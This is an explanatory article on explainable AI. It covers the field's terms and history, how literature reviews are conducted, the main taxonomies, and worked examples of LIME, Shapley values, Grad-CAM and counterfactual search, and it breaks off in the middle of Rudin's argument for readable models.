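# Surveys of explainable AI, agents and robots: how explanations are classified and what the reviews found

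## What explainable AI is and how its literature is reviewed

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs and actions of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because many of the best-performing systems learn their internal workings from data, and even the engineers who train them cannot easily interpret those workings. Researchers have proposed so many ways to explain these systems that others now write surveys to classify them, and a few have written surveys of the surveys.

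### Basic terms

Suppose a bank uses a model trained on the records of past customers to decide on loans. The model takes in forty facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends to anyone who scores 0.80 or more. One applicant scores 0.74 and receives a refusal letter.

The model is a black box if a person cannot follow how it gets from the forty facts to 0.74. This may be because the company that sells the model keeps its workings secret, or because the workings are open to inspection but too complex to understand, as in a neural network with millions of numerical weights.

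The explanandum is the thing to be explained, which here could be the single refusal or the model as a whole. An explanation of the refusal (a local explanation) may reveal little about the whole model, which needs a global explanation. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also allow for explainees that are other software agents, though most of the literature is about explaining to people. The applicant may want to hear that the score would have passed 0.80 with debts of €6,000 instead of €9,000, but this is of little use to an engineer looking for a fault in the model or a regulator who suspects that it penalises certain postcodes.

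Three related terms recur throughout the field. A working definition of interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model directly, without extra tools. A list of five rules like "refuse anyone with more than two missed payments in the past year" is an interpretable model. Explainability is broader because it also covers systems that people come to understand through post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. Transparency means that a person can follow the mechanism that turns inputs into outputs.

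The distinctions between these terms are not firm. Schwalbe and Finzel define interpretability more strictly, requiring that a person also understand the model's purpose. They concede that a model stops being interpretable when its structure becomes too complex for the person trying to understand it. A rule-based model is interpretable with five rules, for example, but probably not with five thousand. Many authors use the three terms interchangeably, which is mostly harmless in conversation but makes it harder to find relevant papers by keyword.

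### From printed rules to a legal duty

The idea of explainable AI is much older than the name. Schwalbe and Finzel trace it to 1958, when John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed programs that would reason over statements in a formal language that people could also understand. Expert systems put something like this into practice by storing a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. An early one, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and their treatment. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that explanation started partly as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who was building the program, added a RULE command that displayed the rule then in use, in the programming language LISP. The team realized that showing the same rule in English would give a physician some justification for the question on the screen.

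Two further commands, WHY and HOW, let the physician inspect the whole chain of reasoning. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in *Methods for Generating Explanations* in which the program displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints three facts already established about the organism, then the rule that combines them with the answer. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8 on the program's own scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displays the next rule up, which uses the family to identify the organism. HOW displays the grounds for each fact. For one laboratory finding, the program eventually prints "You said so", with the number of the question that the physician had answered.

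All this was possible because the rules that drove the program were also the text of its explanations. The developers learned from MYCIN's poor answers that this approach was limited, because a rule does not contain the reason it holds. The program could print that certain findings point to a certain organism, but it had no information about the medical mechanism that connects them. This was a bigger problem for students than for other users because students did not already know the rules. A later survey of 200 physicians found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system, though it did not test how explanations affected them.

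Expert systems lost favour in the 1990s because, according to Schwalbe and Finzel, so much expert knowledge is implicit and hard to write down. Schwalbe and Finzel credit the first use of the abbreviation XAI to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, a paper about a training game for the US Army. The player commands about 120 computer-controlled soldiers in urban combat. As the software controlling such soldiers grew more complex, it became harder to see how an order led to what the soldiers did, and trainees might blame the software for failures caused by their own orders. So the developers added explanations to the replay of each mission. The player clicks on a soldier and picks one of five questions about the platoon, such as what its mission is or how much ammunition remains, and the program answers by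 filling in a sentence template from its log.

The game had the same limitation as MYCIN. It could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before assaulting a building, because the program stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. The developers removed the explanations for smaller units, partly to keep players' attention on platoons and partly because the explanations had exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of the soldiers said it had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanations. Van Lent and colleagues planned to test those separately.

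The term "explainable AI" became common only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme under that name in May 2017. By then the typical AI system had no hand-written rules that it could print as an explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Conveying future behaviour requires far more than a record of one decision. The agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation, and one of the twelve research teams worked only on that subject.

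The other eleven teams built systems, using approaches that DARPA had outlined in advance. One was to modify neural networks so that they learn features a person can recognise. Another was to train models with a more readable structure from the start. A third was to take a finished model and infer a simpler one that behaves roughly like it. Later surveys call this third approach model-agnostic because it needs only the original model's inputs and outputs. The programme set two kinds of problem. In the first, an analyst receives a system's classifications of images and video. In the second, an operator has to understand what an autonomous vehicle did on a mission. The second kind belongs to what researchers call explainable agency, which has its own literature.

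European law also encouraged research on explainable AI. The *General Data Protection Regulation*, adopted in 2016 and applicable since 25 May 2018 (Article 99, gdpr-info.eu), restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 permits such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards. The preamble mentions one, but a preamble is not binding by itself, so lawyers could argue for years over whether a "right to explanation" existed, while papers on XAI kept citing it as a motive.

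The EU's highest court has ruled on a case much like the bank's refusal. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the customer is entitled to an explanation under a separate provision that promises "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, as the sentence about €6,000 of debt does. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or supervisory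 authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

### Kinds of review

In a narrative survey, the authors read the papers they know or can find, select what they think matters and organise it. Such surveys are often the best introduction to a field, but readers cannot tell which papers the authors missed, so counts taken from them deserve little weight. A systematic review follows a stated protocol for search, selection and data extraction, which others can repeat and criticise. A meta-analysis pools the numerical results of separate studies into one estimate, for example of how much explanations improve people's decisions, so the studies must have measured comparable things.

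A survey of surveys reviews other reviews. Schwalbe and Finzel wrote one covering more than 50 surveys, and they describe two earlier ones covering 53 and 18. This format works well for comparing categories and terms but poorly for counting studies. One popular primary study (an original paper, not a review) can appear in a dozen surveys, so adding up their totals counts it a dozen times.

Titles and keywords don't reliably show what kind of review a paper is. Schwalbe and Finzel list "Meta-Analysis" among their keywords, but they merge terminology and concepts and don't pool effects. The University of Alberta's *Surveys*, a reading list on the subject, groups general surveys, a systematic review of explainable agents and robots, and a "literature meta-review" for DARPA under one heading.

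### A systematic review, step by step

The reviewers begin with a question narrow enough to answer by counting, such as how often researchers who propose explanations for robots test them with people. They turn it into a search string, a combination of words that a paper must contain, such as "robot" together with "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent". A small change in wording can greatly change the number of matches. When Schwalbe and Finzel searched Google Scholar for "XAI taxonomy toolbox guide", they got about 80 matches. With "explainable AI" in place of "XAI", they got more than 300.

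Reviewers next choose which databases to search. A collection run by an engineering society will favour engineering papers. Google Scholar covers nearly everything, but it ranks its results in an order that can change. Schwalbe and Finzel read the titles of the first 300 results for each search, so their selection depended partly on that ranking.

The reviewers also set inclusion criteria, preferably before they look at any results. For example, they might include only papers in English, from 2010 onwards, that present a working system. They then apply the criteria to titles, then to abstracts and finally to full texts. In careful reviews, two people screen the papers separately and then settle their disagreements. Many reviewers also follow the references of the papers they keep. Schwalbe and Finzel did this, and they also added works that the referees of their own paper had suggested. Adding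 referees' suggestions improves coverage, but nobody else could reproduce those additions from the protocol.

Some reviews add a quality threshold. The reviewers score each paper on a checklist, which may include whether it describes its method and reports how many people took part, and drop papers that score below a set mark. Schwalbe and Finzel used looser criteria to narrow more than 70 surveys to the 50-odd they discuss in detail. These included focus, length and citations per year, though citations measure how well known a survey is rather than how sound it is.

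In the last step, data extraction, the reviewers fill in the same form for every remaining paper, recording the year, the type of system, the type of explanation, whether people tested it and, if so, how many. The percentages in a review come from these forms.

### How one rule changes a percentage

A review's rules for including papers can change the percentages it reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 papers propose explanations for robots. Researchers tested the explanations with people in 30 papers and evaluated them only by computation in 20. The other 50 describe a method, and perhaps an example, with no evaluation. A review of all 100 papers would report that 30% tested with people. If the review had the reasonable rule that a paper must report some evaluation, it would include only 50 papers, and the same 30 would make up 60%.

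Other rules move the figure by other amounts:

| Rule for including a paper | Papers kept | Tested with people | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any paper that proposes an explanation | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| The paper reports some evaluation | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| The paper has at least six pages | 60 | 26 | 43% |
| The paper appeared at a venue for human-computer interaction | 25 | 20 | 80% |

The work in the 100 papers is the same in every row, and all four percentages are correct. They differ because they have different denominators, and each is misleading only when someone quotes it as the share for "the field".

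The extraction form can also change the result. If the reviewers count only tests with at least ten participants, and 12 of the 30 tests had fewer, the first row falls from 30% to 18% of the same 100 papers.

This is most misleading in comparisons over time. If one team publishes the 30% in 2019 and another, using the stricter rule, publishes the 60% in 2024, a reader who looks only at the figures will conclude that testing with people doubled in five years. To find out whether testing changed, one would have to apply the same rule to the papers from both periods.

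## How the main taxonomies sort explanation methods

Published taxonomies of explanation methods differ in wording and detail, but most sort methods by the same four properties: whether the model is readable in itself or the explanation is added afterwards, whether the method needs access to the inside of the model, how much of the model it explains, and what form the explanation takes.

### Four properties of a method

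The first property separates interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. A common kind of post-hoc explanation is a surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate the black box. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 program Trepan, for example, builds a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) to imitate a neural network. It runs cases through the network, records the outputs, and chooses the tree's questions to reproduce them. Because Trepan can invent as many cases as it needs, it has plenty of data even for the questions near the bottom of the tree, where an ordinary tree-building program may have only a few records left.

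The same tree can count as either kind of explanation. If the bank from the previous section keeps using its network to make decisions and uses the tree to explain them, the explanation is post-hoc, and it may be wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree. If the bank replaces the network with the tree, the tree is an interpretable model. Some researchers argue that only interpretable models are acceptable for serious decisions.

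Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need, which Schwalbe and Finzel call portability. A model-specific method needs internals such as weights or gradients. A model-agnostic method does not, so an outside auditor could use it, and the bank could keep using it after buying a different model. A method's stated purpose is a poor guide to its portability. Craven and Shavlik designed Trepan for neural networks, but it only queries the network and could therefore explain any classifier, as Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. Even a model-agnostic method usually requires permission to submit new cases, which an applicant with a single refusal letter does not have. Guidotti and colleagues set aside the problem of explaining a model from a fixed list of past decisions because they found too little work on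 it.

A global explanation of a model and a local explanation of one of its decisions can conflict without either being wrong. For example, missed payments might decide most of the bank's refusals, while an applicant who never missed a payment is refused because of debts.

Explanations also take several forms:

- scores for the input features
- if-then rules
- examples, such as a typical past applicant who resembles this one
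- counterfactuals, such as the sentence about €6,000 of debt
- pictures, such as a heat map over a photograph
- text

These forms overlap because some describe the content of an explanation and others its presentation. For example, a heat map is a picture made of scores, one for each region of the photograph, and a sentence may express a rule or a counterfactual.

### Three influential schemes

Guidotti and colleagues first classify methods by the problem they solve. They define four problems formally, by what the researcher starts with and what the method returns. In their notation, *b* is the black box and *D* is a set of data.

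| Problem | Starting point | Result | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | *b* and *D* | A readable model that imitates *b* on all inputs | A tree that copies the network's verdicts |
| Outcome explanation | *b*, *D* and one record | A readable account of *b*'s output for that record | The facts that counted most against one applicant |
| Inspection | *b* and *D* | A picture or text about *b*'s behaviour | A curve of the average score as debts rise |
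| Transparent design | *D* alone | A readable model | A rule list that the bank uses instead of a network |

They distinguish an imitation's fidelity from its accuracy. If the tree and the network give the same verdict on 950 of 1,000 applications, the tree's fidelity is 95%. Its accuracy depends on how often its verdicts match what the customers later did, and a tree with perfect fidelity repeats every mistake the network makes.

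Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the form of the explanation, the type of black box and the type of data. Their main table lists 54 methods, of which 22 explain a whole model, 13 inspect one, 12 produce a transparent model and 7 explain single outcomes. All seven outcome methods date from 2015 or later, and Guidotti and colleagues describe outcome explanation as the approach then attracting the most research. The survey is narrative, so these counts reflect its own selection of methods. The scheme covers only classifiers that work on tables, images or text.

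*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) is an introduction for newcomers, and its scheme is the closest of the three to a plain list of properties. It classifies each method by three properties: the complexity of the model (readable in itself, or in need of a post-hoc method), scope (global or local) and dependence on the model (specific or agnostic). Guidotti and colleagues instead combine scope and timing into a single choice among four problems. Their categories are easier to use as chapter headings but harder to apply to a method that solves two problems at once.

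Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sort about 400 contributions into two main groups, transparent models and post-hoc explanations, and subdivide each. They liken this division to the one Guidotti and colleagues draw between designing a transparent model and explaining a black box.

They describe three levels of transparency, and a model that meets one level also meets the ones after it. A simulatable model is small enough for a person to work through as a whole, like a list of five rules. A decomposable model has inputs, parameters and calculations that a person can understand one at a time. A list of five thousand rules may still be decomposable, though nobody could hold it in mind. A linear model may not be decomposable if its inputs are obscure, such as a ratio built from a dozen other figures. The weakest level, algorithmic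 transparency, requires only that a person can analyse mathematically how the model produces outputs from inputs.

They list six families of post-hoc explanation: text, visual, local, by example, by simplification, and feature relevance. One method can belong to several families, because "local" describes the scope of an explanation, "visual" its presentation and "simplification" how it is produced. They built a second taxonomy for deep learning alone, with categories based on the parts of a neural network, such as its layers.

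The scheme's other distinctive feature is its attention to audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a system as explainable, to a given audience, if it gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability) meets all three levels of transparency, but they note that it may still need charts for people without statistical training. They also match nine goals of explanation to the audiences that have them, and list the papers that pursue each goal. By far the longest list is of papers that seek to inform the user about the model or the problem. Only nine papers appear under trustworthiness, which many authors call the main aim of the field, and only one under privacy.

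### LIME: a simple model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME looks for a simple weighted sum that gives nearly the same outputs as the model for cases close to the one being explained. Such a sum may exist even when the model is too complicated to summarise as a whole.

One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorts internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain the classification of one post, LIME first represents the post as a list of its words, each marked 1 for present. It then creates thousands of variants by deleting words at random, which changes their marks to 0, and runs the classifier on each variant. Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum of the marks to the classifier's outputs, using at most *K* words, a limit the user chooses.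 Variants closer to the original count more in this fit, so one missing two words counts much more than one missing fifty. The explanation is the list of words used in the sum, each with the positive or negative number that multiplies its mark.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as a minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black box, *x* the case to explain, and *G* a family of simple models from which LIME picks one, *g*. The term Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. In the example it is zero for up to *K* words and infinite beyond that. The other term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

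$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each *z* is a variant and *z′* is its list of ones and zeros. *D* is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The classifier labelled 94% of the test posts correctly. For one of its predictions, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words that mattered, though they have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the training data, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

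LIME is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, and it produces a set of scores. It needs to query the model many times. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants of the input, but explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

The LIME paper describes two limits of the method. First, an explanation can use only the parts into which LIME divides the input. For images, these are patches of similar pixels that LIME greys out, so it could not explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image. Second, the model may be so irregular, even near the case being explained, that no weighted sum imitates it well. Users can detect this by checking how well the sum fits the model's outputs for the variants.

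Researchers also disagree somewhat about how stable the results are. Two runs on the same post can produce different scores because the variants are random, and changing σ changes which variants count as near. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to the randomness because distant variants have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on LIME, demonstrates several sources of uncertainty and cautions users against overlooking them.

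### Shapley values: dividing the difference among the features

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them to divide a model's output among the input features, in a method called SHAP.

The calculation starts from the base value, the output one would expect without knowing anything about the applicant. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each new fact moves the expected output up or down, and the feature receives that movement as its contribution. Since the movement can depend on which facts are already known, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

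$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features known before feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a smaller bank's model uses only income and debt. For one applicant, the expected approval probability is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with income known, 0.20 with debt known and 0.60 with both. There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

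| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 |
| Debt first | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.30 | 0 |

The two averages add up to exactly the rise from 0.30 to 0.60. The average for income equals the whole rise and the average for debt is zero, although learning the debt changed the expected output in both orders.

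It would be easy to read this zero as meaning that the model ignores debt. The following invented model shows why that is wrong. One applicant in five has a high income, and in both income groups half have large debts. The model gives these approval probabilities:

| | Small debts | Large debts |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Low income | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The average score is 0.30 over all applicants, 0.50 over those with high incomes and 0.20 over those with large debts. An applicant with a high income and large debts therefore has the four figures above. Large debts lower the scores of people with low incomes but raise those of people with high incomes, perhaps because the model has learned that high earners with large loans tend to repay. With small debts, this applicant would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.60. If the bank approves everyone at 0.50 or above, the applicant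 is approved only because of the large debts, yet the Shapley value of those debts is zero.

So a feature's Shapley value is its share of the gap between one output and the average output. A value of zero can mean either that the model never uses the feature or that the feature's effects cancel out. The value does not predict what the model would do if the applicant changed the feature. It is even further from showing whether paying off a loan would make this person more likely to repay the next one, which depends on the world rather than on the model.

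Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a proof about explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers to a base value, as LIME does. Among these, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. First, the numbers and the base value must add up to the model's output. Second, a feature absent from the input must receive zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its number must not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third condition. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses different weights, with the most weight on variants that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. This version, Kernel SHAP, is model-agnostic.

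The proof applies only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be unknown, and different definitions give different Shapley values. For example, suppose a model ignores debt and outputs 0.60 for high incomes and 0.20 for low ones. Half of all applicants have high incomes, so the average output is 0.40. Among applicants with large debts, three quarters have high incomes, so the average is 0.50. Learning that someone has large debts therefore raises the expected output by 0.10, because it makes a high income more likely. An applicant with a high income and large debts gets a Shapley value of 0.15 for income and 0.05 for debt, even though the model does not use debt.

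This follows from Lundberg and Lee's definition, which uses the expected output given the known features. To simplify the calculation, they allow an approximation that treats the features as independent. Debt then gives no information about income and receives 0, while income receives the full 0.20. A bank that wants to know which facts its model uses should prefer the second result, even though Lundberg and Lee present the method behind it as an approximation.

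Practical software has to approximate Shapley values, because forty facts about each applicant give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sets of features to consider. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast for every model as the number of features grows. Model-agnostic versions use a sample of the sets, while model-specific versions are faster because they exploit the model's structure. For a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network.

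### Grad-CAM: a heat map from inside a network

LIME and Kernel SHAP both work from outside the model, whereas Grad-CAM, developed by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses the intermediate results of a convolutional network. Such a network scans an image for small patterns and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that *Grad-CAM* discusses, that records how strongly a certain pattern occurs in each part of the image. One map might respond to pointed ears and another to wheels.

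To explain why a network labelled a photograph "tiger cat", Grad-CAM first calculates how much a tiny increase in each cell of each map would raise the "tiger cat" score. These sensitivities are the gradients in its name. It averages them over each map to obtain one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In this formula, *y^c* is the score for class *c*, *A^k* is the *k*-th feature map, *i* and *j* pick out a cell, and *Z* is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces any negative totals with zero:

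$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Enlarging the result to the size of the photograph gives a heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably belong to other classes, such as a dog in the same picture. When they kept the negative cells, the map sometimes highlighted more than the cat.

Grad-CAM needs much less computation than LIME because it uses one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, with no random variants of the input. But it cannot explain a model whose internals the owner keeps secret. It is model-specific in a fairly loose sense, since it works on many kinds of convolutional network without modification. An earlier method, CAM, required developers to replace the network's final layers and retrain it. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, this raised the classification error rate by about three percentage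 points. Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than class labels, such as a word in a caption.

The map can mark where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show whether the network relied on the cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combine it with guided backpropagation, which picks out fine lines but produces almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". The combined picture shows the stripes and leaves out the dog. It still only shows a location, and a person has to guess what about that location mattered.

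### Counterfactual search: the nearest different answer

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explaining a decision by telling the person what would have led to a different one. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. A person refused a loan may care more about this than about which factors the model used.

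Finding such a statement resembles training a model in reverse. During training, the data stay fixed and the software adjusts the model's weights until the outputs are right. Counterfactual search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output reaches a target, while keeping the changes small:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The applicant's real data are *x*, the altered version is *x′*, and the desired output is *y′*. The function *d* measures how far apart *x* and *x′* are. The software solves for *x′*, then raises λ, which increases the penalty for missing the desired output, and repeats this until the output is close enough to *y′*. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points because it can get stuck. The different solutions also give the applicant alternatives.

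The choice of *d* strongly affects the results, as they show with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would have given each student the average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned impossible values such as a race of −0.3, on a scale where 0 stood for white and 1 for Black. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search changed the grade averages instead, in one case from 2.7 to 8.4. Squared distance favours many small changes, and it treats a few points of grade average as equal to a few points on the exam, although grade averages vary far less.

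To fix this, they divided each change by the feature's typical spread among the students and added up the absolute changes instead of the squares. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes explanations shorter. The grade averages now stayed the same. One Black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white.

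The counterfactuals for both of the Black students among the five examples included a change of race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a fact may still matter even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The counterfactuals for the white students, for example, did not change race, though the same network was plainly using it.

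The nearest counterfactual is not always the most helpful, since an applicant can pay off debts but cannot become younger. The search also treats features as independent. It might return a higher income with everything else unchanged, even if the applicant could realistically earn more only by changing jobs, which would alter other facts the bank considers. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because they think accurate causal models are too hard to build and to explain to the public.

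### Where the four methods fit

| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Scores for a few features |
| Shapley values | Inputs and outputs for Kernel SHAP, internals for Deep SHAP | Scores for all features |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | Heat map |
| Counterfactual search | Inputs and outputs in principle, gradients in the published experiments | Altered input |

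All four methods are post-hoc and explain one output at a time, so two of the four properties don't distinguish them. Local methods can still help explain a model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, add a procedure that selects a varied set of cases and presents their LIME explanations together.

Counterfactual search is hard to classify by the access it needs. A counterfactual statement concerns only inputs and outputs, and the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper describes explanation without opening the black box. But they searched with ADAM, an optimiser that uses gradients, which a bank's customer could not obtain from the scores alone. Someone with only query access would need a slower search by trial and error.

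Some of these methods are also hard to place in the published schemes. LIME belongs to at least three of the six post-hoc families that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list, because it is local, builds a simplified model and produces feature relevance scores. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that counterfactuals lay outside the existing taxonomies, and neither Guidotti and colleagues nor Barredo Arrieta and colleagues gave them a category of their own. Guidotti and colleagues' survey includes a method by Tolomei and colleagues for recommending changes that would turn a model's negative prediction into a positive one. This is very close to a counterfactual, but the survey lists it as a feature-importance explanation of the whole model.

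The same survey, by Guidotti and colleagues, puts attribution methods in different categories. LIME and Grad-CAM are under outcome explanation, while integrated gradients is under inspection, although it also divides a single prediction among the input features. The survey lists a 2010 method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, a forerunner of SHAP, under transparent design, which is for models that are readable in themselves. But it describes the method as a model-agnostic way to explain individual predictions of black boxes, so by its own definitions the method should be with LIME.

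## Where the categories are disputed

Many taxonomies first separate interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. Researchers disagree about which models a person can actually understand, and about whether anyone should rely on post-hoc explanations for serious decisions.

### What counts as a readable model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. He found that papers used "interpretable" for several properties, often without defining the term. He also distinguished the three senses of transparency that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later used as levels. Simulatability again means that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, and decomposability means that each part makes sense by itself. But Lipton's algorithmic transparency means that people understand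 the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution even with new data.

A large model can be transparent in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose the bank uses a perfectly balanced decision tree with 4,095 nodes, of which 2,048 are final verdicts. A clerk can reach any verdict by answering eleven yes-or-no questions, but nobody could keep all 2,048 routes in mind or say in general whom the tree refuses. Lipton noted that a tree can be very large even when each path through it is short, and suggested that simulatability might need two subtypes. The tree is still decomposable, because each question makes sense by itself. Its algorithmic transparency is doubtful, because the usual tree-building programs pick the best available question at each step, a method that is easy to describe but does not guarantee the best tree.

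A linear model with a thousand engineered features, by contrast, is algorithmically transparent, because with the usual penalty on large weights, training provably ends at one best set of weights. But the model is not simulatable, since nobody would multiply a thousand features by their weights by hand. Nor is it decomposable, because the features mean little to a reader. One might be the logarithm of this month's card spending divided by the average for the past year.

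Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large model of these kinds may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warned against trusting weights that look intuitive. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

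Later surveys kept Lipton's three terms but changed them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat them as levels, which doesn't work with Lipton's definitions. A neural network with six weights is small enough to calculate by hand, but there is no proof that its training reaches a unique solution. The levels are more plausible if algorithmic transparency refers to the finished model instead of its training, as some authors define it. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, say that a nearest-neighbour model is algorithmically transparent because anyone can understand the procedure of finding the most similar past case and copying its class. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) keeps Lipton's meaning. Calling a model "algorithmically transparent" is therefore ambiguous unless the author defines the term.

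Lists of interpretable models also conflict. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) lists random forests as interpretable, although they combine the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) gives random forests and deep neural networks as examples of opaque models. *Explainable AI* (2021) calls support vector machines transparent, although they often separate classes with a boundary in a space with too many dimensions to picture.

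Researchers can settle such cases by testing people. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), researchers gave people mathematical formulas with multiple-choice questions. They tested simulatability by asking for a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes. Such tests have no standard protocol, and many researchers use a rule of thumb instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. This is sensible, but a tree that a statistician can follow may be too deep for a loan applicant.

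### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy for black boxes in courts, hospitals and banks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box.
2. An explanation that does not match it perfectly is sometimes wrong, so people cannot trust it or the black box.
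3. When the data consist of meaningful features, a readable model is often just as accurate.
4. People should therefore use the readable model for high-stakes decisions.

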